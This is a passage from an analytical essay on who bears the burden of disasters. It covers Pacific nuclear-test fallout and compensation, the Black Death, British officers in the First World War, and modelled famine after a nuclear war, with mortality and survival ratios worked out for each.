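The effect elsewhere in the islands is much harder to judge. In the 1990s, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). But screening finds many small thyroid cancers in any population, so we can't tell from this count alone how many the fallout caused.

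The National Cancer Institute therefore projected cancers from estimated radiation doses. In *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, Simon, Bouville and colleagues estimated how much of each important radioactive substance every test had left on every atoll, and from that the dose to people of each age. They then applied the risk seen in other exposed groups, chiefly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Among about 25,000 Marshallese, they projected 170 cancers from fallout, on top of 10,600 that would have happened anyway. The institute's 2004 projection was about 530 cancers from fallout. The number fell mainly because better data reduced the estimated doses to the thyroid and colon.

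| Where people lived | External dose to adults (milligrays) | Share of cancers due to fallout |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap and Ailinginae, 1954 | over 1,000 | 55% |
| Utrik, 1954 | hundreds | 10% |
| Middle atolls | 22–59 | 2.2% |
| Southern atolls | 5–12 | 0.8% |

Only 82 people were on Rongelap and Ailinginae. If they would otherwise have had cancer as often as other Marshallese, roughly 40 of the 170 extra cancers would be among them. The other 130 would be among a much larger group of people whose individual risk rose much less.

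Fallout may account for 0.4 to 3.4 per cent of all the cancers, or about 40 to 370 cases. The projection leaves out other illnesses and the hunger and poor diet that followed the evacuations. The UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council in October 2026 that the tests' health effects had touched virtually every Marshallese family, according to Tamil Guardian. That cannot be true of radiation-caused cancers alone, which amount to about one for every 150 people, but it is plausible if it includes the effects of exile and decades of worry.

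The number of atolls the tests contaminated has been disputed ever since. American compensation recognised four: Bikini and Enewetak, where the bombs exploded, and Rongelap and Utrik. But in 1954 the task force also knew of significant fallout on Ailuk, and left the 400 or so people there because it thought the expected dose did not justify the effort of moving them. Simon and colleagues found that fallout reached every atoll, so the list of four is hard to defend as a record of who was exposed, though the differences between atolls were enormous.

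Treatment also depends on where people live. Marshallese with cancer have to go to Hawaii, the Philippines or Taiwan for treatment, according to *Is it Safe?*, a report for the charity Norwegian People's Aid (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025). Unless they have extra insurance or money, they can take only one companion, and the cost of their care is capped.

### The Nuclear Claims Tribunal

The Marshall Islands became self-governing in 1979 and independent in 1986, under a Compact of Free Association with the United States. As part of the compact, the United States paid $150 million to settle all past and future claims from the nuclear tests, and American courts could no longer hear such claims. The money was meant to earn enough interest to pay the affected atolls and fund a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands.

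The tribunal copied a rule from the American scheme for people who lived downwind of the Nevada test site. Anyone who had been in the Marshall Islands during the tests and later developed a listed illness could get a fixed sum without proving the cause. The tribunal awarded about $96 million to some 2,000 people. That is many more people than the cancer projection would suggest, partly because the list includes illnesses other than cancer. But nobody can tell which cancers came from fallout, so requiring proof would have excluded nearly all of the real victims.

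The awards for land were much larger. Rongelap was awarded just over $1 billion and Bikini $563 million, and the total, including Enewetak and Utrik, was about $2.3 billion. The awards covered the lost use of the land, the cost of cleaning it and the hardship of exile. The tribunal ran out of money after paying about three-quarters of the personal awards and less than $4 million for land, under 0.2 per cent of the land awards. In 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money, arguing that nobody had known the full damage in 1986. The Bush administration saw no legal basis for the request, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Bikinians' case.

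American officials reply that the United States has spent more than $600 million on the islands' nuclear claims, including clean-up, resettlement and medical care. Some of the money did little good. PINA's *Trump-era officials under fire as nuclear fund for Bikini islanders is squandered* (2023) describes how a separate trust fund for the Bikinians fell from about $59 million to about $100,000 in roughly five years after the US Interior Department stopped overseeing withdrawals in 2017. Bikini's own leaders controlled the spending, so Washington is not solely to blame for this loss.

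The two governments signed a renewed Compact in October 2023, and Congress approved it in March 2024, as PINA's *U.S delivers ‘crucial’ compact deal for Freely Associated States* (2024) reported. The United States promised the Marshall Islands about $2.3 billion over 20 years, most of it ordinary support for schools, health care and government. About $700 million goes into trust funds that can help communities affected by the tests, but the United States still regards the 1986 settlement as final and doesn't call the money compensation. The UN human rights office has since called for reparations, the release of classified records and an acknowledgement from the UN body that allowed the tests to continue.

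### French Polynesia

France tested its first bombs in the Algerian Sahara and, after Algeria became independent in 1962, moved the programme to Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) counts 193 tests there from 1966 to 1996. The 41 atmospheric weapons tests, which ended in 1974, caused nearly all of the islanders' exposure to radiation.

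In 2006 France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, published estimates of the doses from six of these tests. It estimated that about 11,000 people received at least 1 millisievert in a year, the legal limit for public exposure from nuclear activities. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) checked the estimates against documents that the French military had declassified in 2013 and put the number at about 110,000, or 90 per cent of the population.

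The first test, Aldebaran, sent fallout over the Gambier Islands on 2 July 1966, almost 11 hours after the explosion. Officials evacuated a visiting French minister but told the inhabitants nothing, and investigators there suggested it might be necessary to play down the real doses to keep people's trust. The CEA's highest estimate assumed that people drank from the main village's stream, but many households drank rainwater from their roofs, which was about 20 times as contaminated. Changing that assumption and making a few smaller corrections raises the estimated maximum dose to a small child from 9.4 to 24.6 millisieverts.

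Most of the 110,000 people come from a much weaker test, Centaure, in July 1974. Its cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the expected 8,500, and a lower wind carried it straight to Tahiti, where most Polynesians live. Again nobody warned them. Philippe and colleagues found that the CEA had counted only one day of fallout at the island's measuring station, which made the deposit 1.36 times too low. For the area around the capital, Papeete, it had also assumed 0.13 times as much fallout as at the station, whereas the original map from 1974 allows up to 0.3:

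1.36 × (0.3 ÷ 0.13) ≈ 3.1

Exposure from the ground and air there could therefore have been about three times the official figure. After adding the dose from food, Philippe and colleagues estimate that a small child in Papeete received 2.03 millisieverts and an adult 0.94. The adult estimate is just below the limit of 1 millisievert and exceeds it only at the top of the margin of error, 1.10. They say that 110,000 people may have received more than the limit, but many of them probably received slightly less. The evidence that the official doses were unreliable is much stronger than the evidence for the exact number of people over the limit.

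French officials had long defended the 2006 figures by saying that experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency had validated them. Those experts thought the real doses might have been even lower, but they had assumed all the French data and calculations were correct, so their review could not have found these errors. The CEA also rejected the new study and in 2022 published a book defending its own work. President Macron, visiting Tahiti in July 2021, said France owed French Polynesia a debt, but did not apologise.

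The number of people above the limit matters greatly for compensation, but it says little about how many became ill. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk* gives the standard estimate of 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert, or one for every 20,000 people who each receive 1 millisievert. If all 110,000 had received exactly that dose:

110,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5.5 deaths

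Some people received several times more, and children are more sensitive than adults, so the true toll is probably higher. Still, the tests probably caused only a small part of the roughly 10,000 cancers that Philippe and colleagues think this population developed between 1975 and 2020. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not, and found no clear link between radiation dose and the disease. It estimated that the tests would cause about 2.3 per cent of thyroid cancers, or 29 cases.

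France has had a compensation law since 2010. In principle, it presumes that the tests caused any of 23 listed cancers in a person who was in a qualifying place during a qualifying period. But the committee handling claims could reject a case if it thought the risk "negligible", and it and the defence ministry accepted 31 of the first 1,039 claims. After Parliament abolished that exception in 2017, almost everyone who met the basic conditions qualified, until a 2018 law excluded people whose dose was below 1 millisievert a year. This threshold made the CEA's tables very important, because a threefold error in them could decide a claim. France had recognised 1,545 victims by December 2026, according to LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026).

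In 2025 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the system had to change. Its rapporteur, the Polynesian deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot, then led a bill that both houses passed unanimously at first reading. According to LCP, the government tried to rewrite it before the final vote on 1 December 2026, but deputies adopted it anyway. Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) reports that the law removes the dose threshold and reopens rejected claims, but tightens some rules on how long people must have stayed in Polynesia. The law also gives victims' relatives more rights. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years. At the earlier average of €70,000 per victim, that would pay for about 33,000 awards.

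The new law may help Algerians less than Polynesians. Casey-Maslen and Østern report that only 2 of 1,026 successful claims under the old law came from Algeria, where victims struggled with the language, the paperwork and the evidence required. Polynesians have deputies in the French parliament, one of whom wrote the new law, while Algerians have had none since independence.

### Kiritimati

Britain tested its first atomic bombs in Australia, but the Australian government would not allow hydrogen bomb tests, and New Zealand refused the use of its Kermadec Islands. Britain instead held nine tests in 1957 and 1958 at Malden Island and Kiritimati, British possessions that now belong to Kiribati. The United States held 24 more near Kiritimati in 1962. Most of the bombs exploded high above the sea, which limited local fallout, so doses to the few hundred islanders and the thousands of British,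 Fijian and New Zealand servicemen were probably far below those on Rongelap. Nobody outside the two governments can properly check this, because British and American studies of the tests' effects on health and the environment are still classified, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*.

### The rest of the world

The five countries that tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere exploded the equivalent of 440 megatons of TNT between 1945 and 1980, about a quarter of that in the Marshall Islands. Everyone alive has received some of the fallout. Casey-Maslen and Østern estimate that it will eventually cause at least two million deaths from cancer and a similar number from heart disease and strokes. They estimate that about a quarter of the cancer deaths have already occurred.

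The cancer estimate depends mainly on two older studies. One is IEER (1991), by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research and a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear war. It took UN figures for the collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people. This was 5.4 million person-sieverts up to the year 2000 and 30.4 million in total. From these the study projected 430,000 deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. The other study projected 1.5 million. The standard risk estimate gives nearly the same result:

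30 million person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 1.5 million deaths

The figure of two million deaths lies between these projections, so the arithmetic is sound. But it assumes that risk is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. Shared among some 6 billion people, the collective dose up to 2000 is about 1 millisievert each, spread over several decades. A person gets roughly that much in a year from natural radiation outside the body. If doses that small do no harm, most of the two million deaths would not occur.

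Casey-Maslen and Østern consider the evidence conclusive that no dose is safe. They cite a study of 310,000 nuclear workers, whose average dose was 17.7 millisieverts and whose cancer risk rose with dose, and one of 680,000 young Australians, who had 24 per cent more cancer in the decade after a CT scan. Both studies are large and give good reason to take low doses seriously. But even the workers received many times the worldwide average dose from fallout, and some children have scans because they are already ill. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the standard risk estimate, uses the proportional rule for safety limits but advises against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict deaths. However, if risk per unit of dose is greater at low doses, as the report's contributors suspect, the estimate of two million is too low.

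Most of the deaths are also far in the future. Carbon-14, which bombs create from nitrogen in the air, takes 5,730 years to lose half its radioactivity and accounts for 85 per cent of the long-term dose. The projection therefore assumes that people will still be dying of cancer at today's rates thousands of years from now, which seems unlikely. The estimate of deaths by 2000 is more useful. With the standard risk it is about 270,000 instead of 430,000, and in either case nobody could distinguish these deaths from the hundreds of millions of cancer deaths from other causes.

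Under the proportional rule, the 170 cancers in the Marshall Islands would mean about 85 deaths among 25,000 people, or one in 300, since about half of cancers are fatal. The 430,000 deaths worldwide would be one in 14,000 people. A Marshall Islander's risk would therefore have been nearly 50 times the world average, and on Rongelap it would have been far higher. Yet the Marshallese would account for only about one in 5,000 of the deaths worldwide, and adding French Polynesia would hardly change that.

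Many of the others lived in the countries that built the bombs, because global fallout was heaviest in the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. One analysis that Casey-Maslen and Østern cite attributes over a million infant deaths in the United States and five European countries to this fallout. The evidence is weak, since it relies on guessing how infant mortality would have changed without the tests, and many other things affected infant mortality in those decades.

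### Who chose the sites

It was reasonable to argue for testing on remote islands, because somebody would be exposed wherever the bombs went off, and fewer people lived near Bikini than near any site in Europe or the eastern United States. The United States also tested in Nevada, but with much smaller bombs. The largest atmospheric test there, at 74 kilotons, was about one two-hundredth as powerful as Bravo, and officials tried not to fire when the wind was blowing towards Las Vegas. The people downwind were mostly white farming families in Utah and Nevada, so race does not fully explain who was exposed.

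Remoteness also only partly explains where the bombs were tested. The communities that kept them away had governments or voters that the testing country needed, which the Marshallese and the people of Kiritimati did not. In 1960 France considered testing underground in a disused mine in Corsica, but gave up the idea when Corsicans protested. Australia and New Zealand could also refuse British hydrogen bomb tests. The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations in 1954, a few weeks after the Bravo test, asking the United States to stop testing or at least take more care. The United States then exploded more than 40 further devices in their islands.

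Casey-Maslen and Østern go further and argue that governments treated Indigenous peoples as expendable. They note that in all nine countries affected by atmospheric tests, including Russia and China, the fallout reached land taken from Indigenous people without their consent. This pattern is strong, but it doesn't by itself establish whether governments acted out of contempt or convenience, because the least populated land in these countries was often where Indigenous people still lived. The Gambier Islands are clearer evidence, since officials there had hours to warn everyone but evacuated only the minister.

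Compensation reflects the same difference in political power. Since 1990 the United States has paid more than $2.5 billion to Nevada's downwinders, test workers and uranium miners, and eligible downwinders get their fixed sums in full. In 2023 the Senate voted to extend the scheme to more places but left out the Marshall Islands. PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023) covers the country's reaction.

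Choosing the site gave these governments much less control than they expected. They misjudged Bravo's power and Centaure's cloud, and the largest bombs spread fallout over their own cities. In 1961 scientists in St Louis reported radioactive strontium in American children's milk teeth. Alarm about this helped bring about a 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric testing. The three governments also wanted to slow the arms race and keep other countries from getting the bomb. France did not sign, and began exploding bombs above Polynesia in 1966.

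## Disasters that fell more evenly, and what happens as the death toll rises

The Black Death, the first wave of a plague pandemic that lasted for centuries, reached Europe in 1347. It killed an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of Europeans in four years, according to *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death*. Even Western Samoa in 1918 lost a smaller share of its people. Historians have often described the Black Death as a universal killer, so it is an obvious candidate for a disaster that hit the privileged as hard as everyone else.

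### Lords, priests and tenants

England has the best records. When a lord who held land directly from the king died, royal officials investigated his estate. Bishops kept registers of new parish priests, and estate accounts noted which holdings had lost their tenants. The rolls that Merriman used for a thesis on the Bishop of Winchester's manors list many of the dead by name.

About 23.6 per cent of the great landholders died, according to Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. *The Black Death and Clerical Prospects in England* (2023) estimates that roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the 9,000 to 10,000 priests who held a parish died. Studies of individual manors have mostly found that between 40 and 60 per cent of tenants died. If half of the tenants died, their death rate was about 2.1 times that of the great landholders (50 ÷ 23.6). That is about as large as the age-adjusted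 gap between Black and white Americans in the first year of COVID-19.

These figures are rough. The great landholders were a small group, nobody has adjusted the rates for age, and manorial records often leave out the landless, who may have fared worse than the tenants. But the gap between lords and tenants is too large to dismiss. Lords could move to another house when plague approached, and their stone buildings probably sheltered fewer rats. Priests were generally better off than their parishioners, but they had to visit the dying, and they died at about the same rate as tenants. The plague also killed a daughter of King Edward III and an archbishop of Canterbury, but we can learn little about the elite's overall risk from individual cases like these or the princes who caught influenza in 1918.

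According to *The sex‐selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues*, several studies have found that plague struck mainly the poor from the fifteenth century onwards. But they also found that the last great Italian epidemics, in the seventeenth century, again killed rich and poor alike.

### Were the victims already frail?

Sharon DeWitte and James Wood looked for an answer in skeletons from East Smithfield, a London cemetery for plague victims. Hunger and disease can leave marks on bones and teeth, and in ordinary times people with such marks tend to die younger. DeWitte and Wood estimated how much each kind of mark raised the risk of death during the plague. They then did the same for ordinary times, using the skeletons of 291 people buried in Denmark shortly before the plague arrived.

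People with some of the marks faced a higher risk of dying in the plague, but the increase was smaller than in normal times in Denmark, the University at Albany reported. The Black Death therefore seems to have killed frail people more readily than healthy ones, but also to have killed far more healthy people than died in an ordinary year. Wissler and DeWitte later suggested the same about the 1918 influenza.

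The method has the same weakness in both cases, because a cemetery contains no survivors. The London study also had to assume that medieval Danes were a fair substitute for Londoners. Other results conflict with the London study. *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* (Godde, DeWitte and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of seventeenth-century Italy in which the less frail were more likely to die of plague. *A Heavy Issue*, a study of Londoners' body size, notes that plague pits contained more healthy people than researchers had expected.

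Frailty is also only a rough sign of poverty. Many of London's plague victims had lived through famines as children, and that hunger could have stunted a craftsman's son as well as a beggar's.

### Did mass death make Europe more equal?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that large falls in economic inequality have nearly always followed mass violence or mass death. Plague, one of his main examples, killed people but left the land intact, so workers became scarce and land plentiful.

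In a textbook model, output depends equally on land and labour, so workers as a group receive half of it and landowners the other half. If the number of workers halves and the amount of land stays the same, output falls to 71 per cent of its old level (√½). Each surviving worker then earns 1.41 times as much as before (0.71 ÷ 0.5), while total rent falls by 29 per cent.

English landowners tried to hold wages down. A statute of 1351 limited carpenters to three pence a day, but by the 1360s many of the Bishop of Winchester's manors were paying four, according to the economic historian Munro. Prices had risen too, so most labourers gained little in real terms until food became cheaper in the later 1370s. In parts of Italy, tax records suggest that the richest tenth owned about two-thirds of all wealth before the plague, but only about half of it a century later.

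Other historians accept much of this for western Europe but doubt that mass death alone was enough to reduce inequality. In Egypt, landholders kept control of the peasants, and the irrigation system decayed. In much of eastern Europe, lords later tightened serfdom, partly because labour was scarce. Guido Alfani found no comparable fall in inequality after the Italian plague of 1630, and thinks that wealthy families had by then learned to use inheritance rules to keep their estates intact. Scheidel himself says that the outcome depended on institutions. Modern epidemics have killed too few people to make labour scarce, and income inequality rose after the five epidemics that the International Monetary Fund studied.

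Even where Scheidel is right, his argument concerns what survivors owned, not who died. A plague can raise survivors' wages and still kill tenants at twice the rate of lords.

### British officers in the First World War

The First World War is a clearer case of a disaster that hit the privileged harder. Bailey, Hatton and Inwood (2022), in *Surviving the Deluge*, calculate that from August 1914 to November 1918 an average of 5.76 in every 1,000 British army officers died each month, about 1.8 times the rate of 3.12 among other ranks. At those rates, an officer who served for the whole war had a 26 per cent chance of dying, and an ordinary soldier 15 per cent.

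Most officers in the First World War, especially early on, came from the upper and middle classes. They were better fed than their men, but junior officers were more exposed because they led attacks on foot. The historian Jay Winter, in *Jay M. Winter, Cambridge University, on Vera Brittain*, says that elite families therefore lost a disproportionate number of sons. Brittain, a writer from one such family, lost her fiancé, her only brother and two close friends.

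Among men who were not officers, class made little difference to the risk of death or injury. Bailey and colleagues traced about 2,400 ordinary servicemen born in the 1890s to their childhood homes in the 1901 census. Men from white-collar homes were, if anything, less likely to die or be wounded than men from manual workers' homes. A fire in 1940 destroyed more than half of the archive from which the sample was drawn, but there is no obvious reason why the loss would have hidden a class difference.

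A man's job in the army affected his risk of death at least as much as his rank did. An ordinary infantryman who joined at the start and stayed in the army had a 29 per cent chance of dying in action, higher than the figure for officers as a whole. Ordinary soldiers made up 94 per cent of the army's dead because there were so many of them.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. In one Italian region, men with low-status jobs and little schooling were more likely to die, while in Australia junior officers and men with an elite education were at higher risk. More recently, American war dead have come increasingly from poorer places. Britain's elite died at a high rate because it expected its sons to lead from the front, and other elites have expected less of theirs.

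### How the death toll limits the gap

No group can lose more than all of its members. If a share *m* of the whole population dies, then:

Highest possible death rate of any group ÷ average death rate = 1 ÷ *m*

When 1 per cent of people die, one group could in principle die at 100 times the average rate. When half die, as may have happened in Europe during the Black Death, no group can die at more than twice the average rate, and when 80 per cent die the limit is 1.25 times. A very deadly disaster will therefore look fairly equal by this measure, whatever caused the deaths.

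But there is no similar limit on how well a small group can do. If 1 per cent of people have a perfect refuge, all of them can survive a disaster that kills everyone else. Some of them have to die only when total deaths exceed 99 per cent. In general, for a group that makes up a share *q* of the population, the lowest possible death rate is zero until *m* exceeds 1 − *q*, and after that it is:

(*m* − (1 − *q*)) ÷ *q*

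If 95 per cent of all people die, a group containing a tenth of the population must lose at least half of its members, since (0.95 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1 = 0.5.

For disasters this deadly, the survival ratio is more useful than the mortality ratio. Suppose 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another die. The mortality ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or 1.19, which suggests that the groups fared almost alike. But 5 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second survive, so the survival ratio is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. If the groups were the same size at the start, four in five survivors belong to the second.

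The table shows how the two ratios change with severity if the danger comes in repeated rounds, each round is equally deadly for everyone, and poor people go through twice as many rounds as rich people.

| Rich people who die | Poor people who die | Mortality ratio | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 96% | 1.2 | 5 |
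| 95% | 99.75% | 1.05 | 20 |

Poor people are twice as exposed in every row, but as the death toll rises, the mortality ratio falls almost to 1 and the survival ratio increases to 20. Differences in survival are certain to disappear only at extinction, when no one survives.

### Modelled famine after a nuclear war

No recorded disaster has killed most of humanity, so the best evidence about one on that scale comes from models. In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

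In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues estimated how many people would starve as a result. They simulated six amounts of soot in a climate model, then fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. In the mildest case, cropland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the world's main crops yielded 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years. In the worst, cropland cooled by nearly 15°C and crop calories fell by about 90 per cent by the third or fourth year.

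The team estimated deaths from crop losses by assuming that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food. It also assumed that half of the grain that normally feeds animals would go to people. Each country would give as many people as possible a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else would starve.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Deaths from the bombs | People without food after two years |
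|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million (4%) |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million (14%) |
| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion (37%) |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion (80%) |

The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which used data from 2010. Subtracting the 5.3 billion deaths from today's population of more than 8 billion leaves about 3 billion survivors, the number Torres cites, but in the model only about one person in five still has food.

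These results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. By the team's figures, if trade stopped and no bomb exploded, 5.2 per cent of people, or about 350 million, would lack food. That is more than would lack food in the mildest war if people ate some of the grain now fed to animals. The deaths in that scenario are therefore due more to closed borders than to soot. *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* modelled a war of the same size and found that food availability would fall by only a few percentage points if trade continued, and by several times as much if it broke down.

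Trade might well break down. Exporters restricted rice sales during the 2007–2008 price crisis, when the shortage was trivial by comparison. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, describes other research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. People could move hardier crops to new areas, farm seaweed, or grow edible microbes in factories. Jehn had help from ALLFED, a non-profit that promotes such foods. He concedes that nobody has worked out how governments would keep cooperating after a nuclear war. The 2022 model is also too optimistic in some ways, because it leaves out shortages of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

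The deepest disagreement is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, calculated a much lower amount. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear winter range from impossible to certain, mainly because nobody knows how well modern cities would burn. Most of the climate studies come from a few researchers who share the same data, but outsiders can't reproduce the Los Alamos work because its code and data aren't easily available. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the two sides divide largely by employer. He suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their interests, which may be true but doesn't settle how much soot would rise.

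The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee largely avoided saying which side was right. It did no modelling of its own, and concluded that there was too much uncertainty at every step to predict the consequences of any particular war. It mainly recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. It also assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons, so its largest war involves 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

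The estimate of 5.3 billion deaths is therefore best understood as what could happen if a great deal of soot rose and governments responded badly, not as a forecast. We can still use it to ask who would survive.

### Income or geography?

The next table gives the 2022 model's estimates of how each country's food supply would change in the second year, assuming no trade and, again, that half of the grain fed to animals goes to people instead. The figures leave out damage from the bombs themselves, so India and Pakistan would fare much worse than the table shows in a war with each other.

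| Country | 16 million tonnes of soot | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.5% | −79% | −99% |
| Britain | −13% | −72% | −94% |
| France | +33% | +11% | −99% |
| Russia | −56% | −89% | −99% |
| China | −41% | −82% | −99.6% |
| India | −0.2% | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | +21% | −16% | −84% |

Geography explains most of this. Cooling ruins harvests soonest in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where most rich countries are. India is closer to the equator, so it can cool further before its harvests suffer. France does well in the smaller wars because it would keep the large amount of food it normally exports, as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains. Australia does best because it is in the less affected Southern Hemisphere and its main crop, wheat, would grow about as well there in a cooler climate.

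In the largest war, the United States loses about 1.5 times as large a share of its food as India. But India keeps 35 per cent of its usual supply and the United States keeps 0.9 per cent, so the share India keeps is nearly 40 times as large. The same effect makes the survival ratio grow as the mortality ratio shrinks. Indians normally have less food per person than Americans, so the gap in food left per person would be smaller, though still very large.

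Income could still matter, but the model can't show how because it leaves out trade, so a rich country can't buy a poor country's grain. The National Academies cite trade studies suggesting that, even after a small war that damaged northern harvests most, the worst effects would fall on countries with high levels of poverty and hunger. Rich importers would outbid them. The same thing happened within Bengal in 1943, where people who lost their means of getting food starved while others still ate.

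Wealth also helps because rich countries feed much of their grain to animals, which gives them a reserve that people can eat. In the mildest war, the United States has 11 per cent less food than usual if it keeps raising livestock as before, but 71 per cent more if people eat half of the feed. In India, the same change reduces the loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, because Indian farmers feed far less grain to animals.

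Income would probably decide who starved after a small nuclear war, and geography would matter more as the war grew. If the world's crops fell by 7 per cent, there would still be plenty of food for people who could pay. If they fell by 90 per cent, few countries would have any to sell, and an American's savings would be worth little unless they could buy food from Australia or a factory. Money might still help a country build those factories. Jehn cites research suggesting that people in low-income countries could remain malnourished without trade and a lot of aid, even if factory-made food worked.

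The model does not estimate who would eat within each country, because it assumes that governments would share food in the way that keeps the most people alive. Governments rarely do this even in good times. In 2020 more than 700 million people were undernourished, although the world grew enough food for everyone.

Australia and New Zealand are the places most likely to survive the largest war, but they are both rich and remote, so we can't tell from their prospects which advantage matters more. Remoteness would also hurt New Zealand, which imports most of its fuel and medicines, and both countries could expect refugees from Asia.

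## What the cases share, where they differ and how far their selection misleads

The table lists the modelled famine after a nuclear war alongside the disasters that have happened. Unlabelled numbers in the fifth column are mortality ratios.

| Case | Hazard | Who controlled the risk | What divided the groups | Size of the gap | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza, between countries | Virus | Nobody, except where islands could close their ports | National income | Twice the income, about half the death rate | Strict quarantine |
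| 1918 influenza, within countries | Virus | Nobody | Class, caste, race | Odds ratio of 1.4 on average; in Bombay, about 7 between low-caste Hindus and Europeans | Shared living conditions, perhaps earlier mild infection |
| Samoa, 1918 | Virus | Two colonial governments | Which of them ruled | 200–240 deaths per 1,000 in the west, none in the east | Nothing; quarantine protected only the east |
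| COVID-19 deaths | Virus | National governments, in part | Age, income, race, occupation | About 2 between developing and rich countries, for infected people of the same age | Unclear; in countries with full records the gap faded after 2021 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Virus, with too few doses | Rich governments and manufacturers | National income | 68.8% fully vaccinated against 3.6%, December 2021 | Larger supply, donated doses |
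| Bengal, 1943 | Scarce and expensive rice | British and provincial officials | Occupation, place | No reliable ratio; labourers and fishermen starved, few Calcutta residents did | Relief, then a good harvest |
| China, 1959–61 | Crop failure and grain quotas | Communist Party leaders | Countryside or city | 2.1 in 1960 | Grain imports, lower quotas |
| Pacific nuclear tests | Fallout | The United States, France and Britain | Place, political status | Marshall Islanders' risk of fatal cancer from fallout nearly 50 times the world average | The end of atmospheric testing; compensation, in part |
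| Black Death in England | Plague | Nobody | Land and rank | 2.1 between tenants and great landholders | Duty to visit the dying, which cost priests their advantage |
| British army, 1914–18 | Combat | Governments and generals | Rank | 1.8, with officers worse off | Infantry service, about as deadly for ordinary soldiers |
| Famine after a large nuclear war (model) | Soot and cold | Nuclear powers | Latitude; income in smaller wars | Food supply down 99% in the United States, 65% in India | Trade and new foods, in theory |

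These gaps can't be ranked because they measure different things. Samoa and the Marshall Islands have the most extreme numbers partly because they are small enough that one decision could expose or protect nearly everybody. A figure for a whole social class, by contrast, includes many people the disaster barely touched.

Income also features less in the table than the phrase "the poor and the colonised" suggests. It matters in most of the cases, but the main division in China was between farmers and city people, and in Samoa between the subjects of two foreign governments.

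### Five routes to an unequal burden

In *COVID-19 mortality and deprivation*, McGowan and Bambra (2022) describe four reasons why a disease kills more people in some groups than in others. People in deprived areas are more exposed, for example because they can't work from home. They also pass the virus on more, since it is hard to isolate in a crowded flat. More of them already have heart or lung disease, and years of hardship may have weakened their immune systems. McGowan and Bambra add unequal access to vaccines and treatment, and unequal losses from lockdowns. These public-health explanations work well for a virus, but they leave out who made the decisions, which matters a great deal for famines and bomb tests. The cases in the table suggest five routes to unequal harm: exposure, vulnerability, late countermeasures, lack of a say in decisions, and unequal recovery.

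Exposure explains much of the harm to the people of Rongelap and the sweepers of Bombay, and also to priests in the Black Death and junior officers in the First World War. It can therefore come with duty or prestige as well as poverty.

Some of the best evidence on vulnerability comes from New Zealand in 1918, where the gap between Māori and European death rates from influenza was much smaller in the army than among civilians.

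Covid-19 vaccines in 2021 are the clearest example of a countermeasure that reached some groups late. After the Bravo nuclear test, some groups were also evacuated later than others, but the delay caused fairly little of the harm.

Lacking a say in decisions harms people through the other routes, because somebody else decides how exposed they are or how long they wait for help. Chinese farmers could not remove the leaders who took their grain, and the United States went on testing after the Marshallese petitioned against it. But those in power sometimes judge well. American Samoans had no say in choosing their governor either, and his quarantine saved them.

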